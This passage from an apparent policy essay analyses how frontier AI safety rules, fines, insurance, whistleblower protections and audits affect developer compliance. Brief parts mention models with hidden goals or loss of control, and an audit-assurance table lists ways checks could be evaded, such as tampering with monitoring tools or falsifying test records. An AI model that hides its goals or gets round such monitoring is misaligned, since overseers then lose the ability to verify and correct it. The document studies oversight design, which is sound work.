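Companies can also spend money on fighting fines. Heyes describes a model by the economist Kambhu in which a stricter standard increases each company's shortfall, making good lawyers more valuable. Once the lawyers have reduced the fine, safety work saves the company less. Suppose a developer with c = 5 can pay 15 for lawyers who halve its fines. At s = 2, it does two units of safety work and doesn't need the lawyers. If the standard rises to 4, doing two units without lawyers would cost it 60, with 20 for the work and 40 in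 fines. It can instead hire the lawyers and halve its safety work to one unit, which would cost 50, with 5 for the work, 30 in fines and 15 in legal fees.

If all ten developers could hire such lawyers, total safety at s = 4 would be about 16.8 instead of 22.3, hardly more than at s = 2. Frontier developers can afford excellent lawyers, who would have many ways to contest unclear promises like those in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

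Some evidence from pollution control suggests that violators often do most of what the law requires. An early White House study, which Heyes cites, estimated that 65% of industrial sources violated their air pollution limits, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time and their excess emissions were 10% of the standard. That looks more like Jones's picture than like firms giving up. It may be a poor guide to AI, though, if partial precautions are sometimes useless. For example, a developer that protects its model weights in nine of the ten places it stores them may still have them stolen from the tenth.

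### When one careless developer is enough

A single careless developer could cause an AI catastrophe, so adding up safety across companies may not measure the risk well. It makes sense for many pollutants, because a tonne from one factory does much the same harm as a tonne from another. If the danger from AI depended only on the least careful of the ten developers, the flat fine would give a safety level of 2 at s = 2, but zero at s = 3 or s = 4, because at least one developer would have given up.

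The graduated fine would give 1 at all of these standards, because the developer with the highest costs stops at one unit however much the law requires. Raising the standard from 2 to 4 would increase the total in the table without reducing the danger. To get two units from that developer, the regulator would have to double the expected fine to 40 per missing unit. Jones's correction prevents a stricter standard from doing harm, but it doesn't make it useful against this kind of danger.

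The overall danger probably depends on every developer, but most of all on the careless ones. Suppose a developer that does no safety work has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that two units of work reduce this to 0.5% and three units to 0.1%. If all ten developers do two units, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%. If four do three units and six do nothing, it is about 27%. Making those four perfectly safe would lower that 27% by less than half a percentage point.

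This strengthens Viscusi and Zeckhauser's warning for frontier AI, as long as violators do give up. A regulator should be willing to accept a lower standard for the careful developers if that is the only way to keep the last one from dropping out. It also matters which developer drops out, and the one in the lead may have the highest costs because a month of testing delays the most valuable model.

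### A floor that is too low

A safety rule can also backfire when everyone obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two companies that contribute to the same product. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
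2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety, or abandons the project.
4. The specialist adds to that level, or abandons the project.
5. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

In the simplest example, a product with safety level 0.50 earns 0.50, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the generalist raises the model's safety to 0.25 and the specialist then raises it to 0.50. Each makes a profit of about 0.19.

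Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that without the rule. But under the rule, the generalist can do no safety work, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist still goes ahead because reaching 0.49 alone costs it 0.240 and it receives 0.245 in revenue, leaving a tiny profit. The generalist earns 0.245 at no cost, more than before. The final product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

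The loss of safety can be larger. With the same costs and an equal split, a floor of 0.40 would reduce safety to 0.40. A floor below 0.375 would have no effect, because the generalist would earn more by investing as before. A floor between 0.50 and 2 would make the product safer. Above 2, neither company could make a profit, and they would abandon the product.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share the revenue, some safety floor on the specialist alone, set below the unregulated level of safety, makes the product less safe. The theorem assumes that costs rise with the square of the safety added and that the companies choose only safety. They think the proof would work almost identically with steeper costs, and they found the same effect in simulations where companies also invested in performance.

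They also found that regulating both companies can help everyone. If the law requires the generalist to reach 0.50 and the specialist to reach 1, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not rely on a private promise to do this. The specialist moves last and would make more money by adding less safety than it had promised, so without the law the generalist would have no reason to invest more.

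In this model, companies either obey the rule or leave the market. The harm comes from a low floor that applies to only one company, whereas in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model it comes from a standard so high that companies break it. If safety falls after a new rule comes in, the legislature should therefore find out whether companies are violating it. Widespread violations would be a reason to lower the standard or enforce it better. If everyone is complying but model developers have cut back on safety, the legislature should raise the floor or extend it to them.

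SB 53 and the EU's duties for advanced models apply to the companies that build the models, so they avoid the mistake that Laufer and colleagues describe. Their result matters more for proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. It also depends on buyers paying more for safer products, and on the specialist being able to supply whatever safety the generalist left out. A medical software company can test a model's advice about symptoms, but it probably can't tell whether the model has hidden goals. And no specialist is involved if a developer loses control of a model it uses in-house.

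### Choosing the standard and the checks together

Viscusi and Zeckhauser held enforcement fixed, but a legislature can often change it along with the standard. Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, modelled a government that chooses both. A stricter standard gives companies more reason to cheat, so the government has to spend more on catching them, and each further tightening adds more to that spending than the last. The best standard is the one beyond which a little more safety isn't worth what it costs to provide and police. Anything that weakens enforcement, such as corrupt officials, makes the best standard less strict.

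In the ten-developer example with the flat fine of 100, making everyone comply takes one random inspection a year at s = 1, four at s = 2 and nine at s = 3. At s = 4, the developer with the highest costs would have to spend 160 to comply, so it would rather pay the fine even if it were certain to be caught. A legislature that wants to move from s = 2 to s = 3 should ask whether ten more units of safety are worth the cost of the extra compliance work and five more inspections a year. If it raises the standard without adding inspections, total safety falls from 20 to 12.

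Immordino and Pagano found that environmental standards tend to be stricter in countries with higher incomes and weaker in countries with more corruption. This fits their model, but it doesn't prove that governments reason this way, since people in richer countries may care more about a clean environment.

Tolerating some violations can be the best policy when inspections and punishments are expensive. In *To Comply or Not To Comply?*, Arguedas (2008) looked for the best combination of pollution standard, chance of inspection and fine when inspecting and punishing both cost money. If the regulator can't choose the penalties, the best policy leads to compliance only under a certain condition. If the regulator can also choose how the fine grows with the violation, the best fine rises in proportion to it, and the company complies.

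A regulator can also get more compliance from the same number of inspections by choosing carefully which firms to inspect. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, studied an agency that divides a limited budget among different firms to keep violations as low as possible. In most circumstances, the agency spends more on firms for which compliance is expensive, because they have the most to gain from breaking the rule.

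Suppose the regulator with four inspections a year knows each developer's costs. It could give the developer with the lowest costs about a 7% chance of inspection and the one with the highest costs about a 73% chance. All ten would then comply with a standard of 2.7 instead of 2, which would raise total safety from 20 to 27 without higher fines. The least careful developer would be safer too.

Whether a stricter rule produces less safety depends on whether the regulator knows what compliance costs. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* finds that when an enforcement agency cares more about the benefits of compliance than about its costs, a legislature can almost eliminate the resulting distortions by setting the agency's budget well, provided the agency has good information about firms' costs. Developers may try to distort that information, exaggerating their costs if high costs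 lead to a gentler standard and understating them if high costs lead to more inspections.

Strict standards can also use up the regulator's time. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), Mendeloff argued that OSHA had regulated few toxic substances partly because it made each rule so strict. Stricter rules needed more evidence to survive in court. Industry had challenged every major OSHA rule except a 1977 limit on the chemical acrylonitrile, which the agency had made less strict than was technically feasible.

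If five substances do equal harm, one rule that removes 95% of the harm from one of them reduces total harm by 19%, while five rules that each halve the harm from one substance would reduce it by 50%. Mendeloff admitted that the evidence for his argument was much weaker than the logic. Still, a small AI regulator could face the same choice if it spent three years perfecting a rule on cyberattacks and had no rule on loss of control.

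### What changes with a few large developers

Much of this research assumes that an agency oversees many firms and can check only a fraction of them. With six frontier developers, a regulator could inspect every one each year. The chance of catching a violation would then depend more on whether inspectors could recognise careless work than on the number of inspections. A fixed maximum fine is a more realistic assumption, since the legislature sets it by law and the regulator can't change it.

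The drop in compliance could also be more sudden. Among thousands of factories with different costs, a few will stop complying each time the standard gets slightly stricter, and the agency can see the trend. Frontier developers hire from the same small group of researchers and use similar methods, so their costs may be more alike. If all ten developers in the example had c = 5, they would all comply up to a standard of about 2.8 and stop just above it, and total safety would fall from 28 to zero.

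Competition could have a similar effect even if developers' costs differ. Suppose each violator takes business worth 5 from every rival that still complies, and the standard rises from 2 to 2.1. Under the flat fine, the developer with the highest compliance costs now faces a cost of 44, so it stops complying. The lost business raises the next developer's cost of complying from just under 40 to almost 45, so it stops too. Each of the remaining developers then loses another 5, and this continues until none comply. Without the competition, only one developer would have stopped complying under the higher standard.

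This is a simplified version of the fear Anthropic gave as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone. The regulator can reduce the risk by checking the developer most likely to be the first to drop out, because its compliance helps keep the others compliant. The regulator can also prevent violators from keeping the business they gain.

In a small market, a large developer may also try to get a rule weakened by seeming certain to defy it, which no firm can do in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model. Before lowering the standard, a legislature should work out how it could enforce the one it wants. In the original example, four random inspections a year would be enough to hold all ten developers to s = 3 if the fine were 225 instead of 100, and the higher fine would cost the government very little if nobody had to pay it.

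## Can penalties deter a developer with billions at stake?

Raising the fine from 100 to 225 worked for the ten imaginary developers because none of them had much to gain from a violation. A real frontier developer may gain $100 million by releasing a model a few weeks early. State laws in California, New York and Illinois set maximum fines of $1 million to $3 million per violation, and the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Whether such fines deter a developer depends on how much it would gain from the violation and how likely it is to have to pay.

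### Becker's condition

The standard analysis comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. Suppose a developer gains an amount g by skipping an assessment, and has a chance p of having to pay a fine F. On average, the violation leaves it better off by g − pF. If it cares only about money, it will comply when that number is negative, which means when

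pF > g.

To deter a violation, the expected penalty has to exceed what the developer gains from it. If the gain is $100 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the fine has to be more than $1 billion.

Only the product of p and F matters here, so a government can trade one for the other. A 10% chance of paying $1 billion deters as well as a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, but the second policy needs far fewer inspectors. Inspections are expensive and fines cost the government almost nothing, so Becker concluded that the fine should rise to the violator's entire wealth and inspections should be rare. Davidson, Martin and Wilson (2012), in *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment‐Proof Firms*, report that economists sometimes call this the "Becker conundrum", because the argument looks compelling but governments rarely punish so harshly.

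### Why governments rarely set ruinous fines

A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer owns $5 billion and gains $100 million from a violation, no fine will deter it once the chance of punishment falls below 2%.

Fines large enough to bankrupt violators also affect companies that obey the law. In Davidson and colleagues' model, investors lend to firms without knowing which ones are breaking the rules. Because a ruinous fine can take money that a violator owes its lenders, they charge every firm more to cover the risk. Violators also borrow too much, because they won't have to repay their full debt after a fine. If inspections are cheap, the best policy in the model is to inspect often and keep fines low enough for firms to survive. If inspections are expensive, something closer to Becker's policy is better.

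That model describes a competitive industry with many firms. There are only six frontier developers, so frequent checks are affordable, but they add little to p if inspectors can't recognise careless work. The cost of borrowing also matters in an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

Courts may also hesitate to impose an extreme fine. Suppose a judge would impose a $500 million fine in 10% of cases. If the law instead required a $5 billion fine, which could close the company, the judge would demand such strong proof that only 0.5% of cases ended in a fine. The expected penalty would drop from $50 million to $25 million. California, New York and Illinois all tell courts to set the penalty according to the severity of the violation, so a judge there couldn't follow Becker and impose the maximum for every breach.

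Ruinous fines also undermine marginal deterrence, because they leave no room to punish worse violations more severely. Suppose the fine for a late safety report would bankrupt a developer. Once it has missed the deadline, it has nothing more to lose by inventing test results or releasing a model that failed its tests. The usual answer is to keep fines for minor breaches moderate, even if such breaches become more common.

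### The maximum fines in four laws

The American laws differ greatly from Becker's policy. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). A developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a misleading statement, or breaking its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, punishes much the same failures. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same maximums and also lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a developer that skips its annual independent audit. Its framework and audit requirements begin in January 2028.

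Legislators had considered much larger sums. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but New York repealed and replaced it. California's legislators had also cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the vetoed SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

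Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute.

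| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days, if revenue is steady |

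The EU's figure is less impressive for a fast-growing company because it depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that pace would be $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million. By the autumn of 2026, the company was taking in that much within a day. A fine in 2027, however, would be based on the much larger turnover of 2026.

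How a court counts violations could matter as much as the maximum penalty for each one. If a court upheld the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers and counted three violations, it could impose at most $3 million. Under the New York and Illinois figures, the same three could cost $7 million if the court treated two of them as later violations. If a court instead counted each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation, 100 days could cost $100 million under SB 53.

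New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, and Illinois charges the same. A year of these penalties would equal less than three minutes of Anthropic's revenue, though companies have little reason not to file.

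### How likely would punishment have to be?

Despite that revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so it had no operating profit from which to pay a fine. Becker's condition depends on how much the company gains from the violation, not on its revenue or profit.

Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size releases a model 20 days sooner by skipping an assessment. If the new model raises revenue by 5% over those days, the developer takes in an extra $185 million. If half of that goes on the computing needed to serve customers, the gain is a little over $90 million. The gain could be much larger if the early release wins customers who stay for years, or close to nothing if rivals have no competing model ready.

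The table shows how likely punishment must be for the maximum fine to equal the gain.

| Maximum fine | Gain of $500,000 | Gain of $100 million | Gain of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | 50% | Can't deter | Can't deter |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 17% | Can't deter | Can't deter |
| $168 million (EU, turnover of $5.6 billion) | 0.3% | 60% | Can't deter |
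| $2.04 billion (EU, turnover of $68 billion) | 0.02% | 5% | 25% |

A $1 million fine can make it worthwhile for a developer to publish a document on time, since not publishing saves little, but it can't by itself make a developer hold back a valuable model, even if the state catches every violation. The EU's maximum fine can deter such a release if the developer's turnover is large and the Commission has a fair chance of proving its case.

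A regulator would also need a higher chance of detection than the table shows. If it can prove only half of the violations it detects and the average fine is half the maximum, the chance of detection has to be four times as high. With a $100 million gain and a turnover of $68 billion, the required chance rises from 5% to about 20%. With a turnover of $5.6 billion, even certain detection would not be enough.

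Taking back the gain from a violation would not deter developers much on its own. If a violation earns a developer $100 million, and punishment means returning that money and paying a $1 million fine, the developer will still profit on average unless punishment is more than 99% likely. A court also can't easily take back a lead over competitors.

### When a developer can't pay

People harmed by a model may be able to sue its developer, and the threat of paying damages can encourage care, as a fine does. This threat works less well on a "judgment-proof" company, one without enough money to compensate its victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company.

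Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, plainly could have paid damages after a disaster. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. These judgments rest on finances from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion. Its revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was more than eight times that. There is therefore little sign that large developers would be unable to pay ordinary damages, even though some are losing money.

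A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $50 billion. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it has. It would refuse to spend $200 million to remove the danger, although doing so would be worth five times the cost. A larger fine wouldn't change this, because the developer couldn't pay it.

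Insurance doesn't currently fill the gap. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payment for each claim. A trillion-dollar loss would use up nearly all the surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which was about $1.1 trillion.

A law could require developers to insure against catastrophes up to the limit of what insurers can pay. Suppose a developer needs $20 billion of cover and has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a loss that large. A fair premium would be $100 million a year. Better testing that halved the chance would save the developer $50 million a year, whether or not a disaster ever happened. With its own money at risk, an insurer could also act like a private regulator by inspecting the company, refusing cover or insisting on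 particular safeguards.

Insurance can backfire because a company that won't bear its own losses has less reason to prevent them (moral hazard). It makes the public safer only if the insurer's pressure on the company outweighs that effect. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine accidents. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, which the developers own jointly. Developers that shared each other's losses would have a reason to care if a rival skipped its tests, and they would know better than most outsiders what a proper test involves. The law would stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, since it would then only be insuring itself.

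This cover would be hard to price because insurers, like developers and regulators, have no reliable estimate of how likely a loss of control is. If competing insurers guessed low to win business, their premiums would falsely reassure developers. Trout also works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

Trout came to doubt that inability to pay was the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would act much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because they are in a race that they say will decide humanity's future. This is only an intuition, but if it's right, the g in Becker's condition includes more than money, and a government may have to threaten a company's place in the race to deter it.

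### Taking the model off the market

A government can deter a developer with billions at stake by removing its model from sale. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market as well as fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The US government's export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 had a similar effect.

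An order to withdraw a model from sale is a larger penalty when the model is worth more. Suppose a developer releases a model 20 days early, each day on sale is worth the same, and the chance of punishment is 25%. Withdrawing the model for more than 80 days would deter the developer, because the expected loss would exceed the 20 days gained. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether a day was worth $1 million or $100 million. In practice, the first days may be worth more because they can win customers from rivals, in which case the order would need to last longer.

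Withdrawal also hurts people who did nothing wrong. A hospital or software company may have built its systems around the model, and the more customers depend on the model, the less willing a regulator will be to withdraw it. The threat won't deter a developer that expects the regulator to back down. Orders that stop new customers from signing up, or that delay the next model, do less damage to existing users and may be more believable. None of these orders stops people from running downloaded copies or the developer from using the model in-house.

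New York legislators are considering a sanction that might affect how developers use their models in-house. A second version of the RAISE Act could limit the computing resources available to AI companies and would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A developer with less computing power can't train its next model as quickly, whatever it does with the current one. However, the limit could also slow safety research unless the law exempted it, and the state would have to know about computing that the company rented elsewhere.

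### What reputation adds

A company that receives a small fine can lose much more than the fine itself if customers react to the news. If a court found that Anthropic had broken SB 53, and customers cut their spending by 1% for a month in response, the company would lose about $57 million in sales, more than fifty times the maximum fine. Staff might also leave, and investors might ask for better terms.

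Customers respond most to faults that affect them. As Trout points out, a developer that stops its models from making things up gains a competitive advantage, so competition already encourages that kind of safety. A customer gets no visible benefit from a test for loss of control and may never learn that the developer skipped it. Reputation therefore gives developers much less reason to guard against rare disasters.

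A disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station damaged nuclear energy's. If one of six developers caused an accident and each lost $10 billion of business, the careless developer would bear only a sixth of the $60 billion loss. It would therefore have too little reason to be careful, and its rivals would want it checked because they would bear the other $50 billion.

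OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. They may have intended to comply anyway and wanted the same duties to bind their rivals. Fines of this size also may not have worried them.

### The case against heavy penalties

Heavy penalties can lead companies to hide their mistakes. Suppose a developer has broken its framework, and an incident that it must report would reveal this. The fine is $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for not reporting. The developer thinks the state has a 20% chance of finding out if it says nothing, so keeping quiet has an expected cost of $400,000. If it reports, it pays $1 million for the breach but keeps a reputation for honesty that is worth $1 million to it. The net cost of reporting is zero, so it reports.

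If both fines rise to $10 million, reporting costs $9 million after allowing for the value of honesty, while keeping quiet costs an expected $4 million, so the company hides the incident. A legislature could avoid this by keeping the fine at $1 million for breaches that companies report and raising it only for those they conceal. The EU addresses another form of concealment by making it a separate offence to withhold documents, mislead the Commission or deny it access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the underlying rules, so a company can't count on a smaller fine for refusing to answer.

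Regulators also make mistakes, and larger fines make those mistakes more expensive for companies that obey the rules. In *Selective Incentives*, a preliminary draft, Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov show that larger fines can therefore reduce the number of companies that comply. In their example, the regulator judges a company correctly three times out of four. Companies' compliance costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some companies earn 1.5 from the activity and others only 0.5, and any company can choose not to engage in it.

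Suppose there are 16 companies, four of which earn 1.5 while the rest earn less. With a fine of 1, two of the four high earners comply and two violate. Of the other 12, three comply and nine stay out. If the fine doubles, all four high earners comply, but the other 12 stay out because even an honest company now has a one in four chance of wrongly paying 2. The total number of companies that comply falls from five to four.

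The number of violators also falls, from two to none. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, that may be a good result, since a company that never trains a frontier model can't lose control of one. The drawback is that three companies that would have worked safely no longer compete or try other approaches to safety. The effect depends on how often the regulator is wrong, which may be quite often while the science of testing remains weak.

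SB 53's fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, legislators wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, can be proportionally larger for small companies because it is never below €15 million. A provider with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of its turnover, ten times the share that a large company risks. The Commission can impose less, but a small company's investors may well consider the worst case.

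Penalties can also delay useful models while adding very little safety. Suppose a rule requires a developer to repeat a test, and for one model the repeat would reduce expected harm by only $2 million, while the delay would cost the developer and its customers $50 million. Davidson and colleagues note that Becker's work contains an answer to this. In the ideal case, the expected fine equals the harm a violation does, and companies break the rule when the benefit is larger. That could suit late paperwork or a redundant test, but it suits loss of control poorly, because the developer would be weighing its own gain against a harm that nobody can estimate well and that it could never pay for. A legislature has better reason to keep fines moderate for paperwork, and to use withdrawal and turnover-based fines for duties whose breach could cause a catastrophe.

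## How can a regulator find out whether a developer complied?

A regulator has to prove that a developer broke a rule before it can fine the developer or withdraw its model. A drafter who asks only for what developers can achieve also needs evidence of what they did. Unless someone knows which developers spent 20 business days testing for loss of control, nobody can tell whether 20 days was realistic or help a developer whose tests went wrong.

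### What developers publish and report

The easiest check is to read what developers publish, which anyone can do. The Midas Project noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers this way. But a system card contains only what the company chose to include. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Companies have good reasons to keep some of these details secret, so a law can't solve the problem just by requiring them to publish more.

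Outsiders may not know which companies SB 53 covers. Brookings estimated that it applies to about five to eight. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to be frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to be a large frontier developer. Other companies may have passed the computing threshold without publishing the figures that would show it.

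A developer can also report its own breaches. A lower fine for reported breaches encourages this only if it is less than the expected cost of keeping quiet. If the fine for a concealed breach is $10 million and the state has a 20% chance of discovering it, a developer that keeps quiet will pay $2 million on average. A fine of $1.9 million for reported breaches would make reporting cheaper, and it would deter breaches almost as well as before because a developer that broke the rule would still expect to pay nearly as much.

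A reduced fine encourages self-reporting only if the developer fears discovery. If the state had a 1% chance of finding the breach, the expected fine for staying silent would be $100,000, and the reduced fine would have to be even lower. Self-reporting therefore can't replace inspections. It also can't reveal a mistake that the developer hasn't noticed, such as a bug that makes a dangerous model look weak.

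### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a skipped test that no document mentions. SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect any employee who reports a developer to the government with reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law, including by failing to follow its published framework. SB 53 also protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") if they report a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a law.

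Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee who reported a concern every month and send its officers and directors a summary every quarter. Directors who receive these summaries will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the concerns.

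The Institute for Law & AI found several gaps:

- The definition of a covered employee is unclear. It could include only a few safety specialists or everyone who works on information security.
- Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.
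- If nobody has broken a law, the danger has to reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. An employee who expects 49 deaths, just below that threshold, may have no protection. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53.

The employee can also sue for damages, and California's *SB 53* lets an employee who wins recover legal fees. Such a lawsuit may worry a large company more than the fine. A more basic problem is that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the developer hasn't broken the law, so even an accurate warning may not lead to any action.

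### Compliance reviews

Whistleblowing depends on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to take a risk. In a compliance review, an outside party routinely checks whether a company did what a rule or its own policy says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices involved.

Possible reviewers include the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. The accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI. The evaluators know the models but have never done a compliance review. A developer could therefore hire both an accounting firm and an evaluator.

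The reviewer could use four kinds of information. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes internal reports and instructions for carrying out a process. For operational information, the reviewer interviews staff and watches them work, and for technical information, it examines system logs or tests the models itself. Afterwards, the company could publish nothing, announce that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. Homewood and colleagues combine these options into three packages:

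| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and experts in relevant fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Shared privately | Nothing | A summary, with key outsiders | Detailed results, with key outsiders |

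A regulator doing a minimalist review could confirm that a company has a safety committee, but probably couldn't discover that the committee's members hadn't read a model's test results before approving it.

Even a comprehensive review can go wrong. Reviewers may be generous because they want to keep their clients, and employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or own shares in the company. Homewood and colleagues wrote mainly about voluntary reviews, in which the company hires the reviewer. A law could weaken the reviewer's incentive to please the company by having the regulator choose the reviewer.

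Vague promises are another problem, since a reviewer can't easily tell whether a company did "appropriate testing". One solution is to translate each promise into specific controls before the review. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, accurate after release. The controls could include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer can then check whether each control exists.

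Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. A company that promises very little can easily pass a compliance review, so a regulator that wants to know whether the public is safe has to ask about both.

### Audits with access to company systems

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also judge whether a developer's practices are adequate. Auditors would use non-public information to verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

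| Level | Time and access | What a good result justifies believing | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to one system and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in that system | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the models' workings | The company ran the tests it described and followed its procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
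| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | The company has no major undisclosed training runs and is not seriously cutting corners | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company complied, even if it had strong reasons and ample means to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

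At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them, much as METR had to when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report using internal documents. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they can examine only a sample. Suppose a developer has 200 test records and an auditor checks 20 at random. If the developer falsified ten of the records, the auditor has about a 66% chance of picking at least one. If it falsified only the most important one, the chance is 10%. If it ran a test in secret and kept no record, the sample won't reveal that test.

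Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought the two higher levels might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon, so nobody could comply today with a law that required AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers can easily afford this. Finding enough qualified auditors who don't depend on the industry will be harder. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay auditors at AAL-3 and above. Some of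 the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if governments required audits.

An audit also goes out of date. A company may change its model or safeguards within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

### What audits found in other industries

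The best evidence that outside checks matter comes from industries that tried to manage without them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, compared American security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care.

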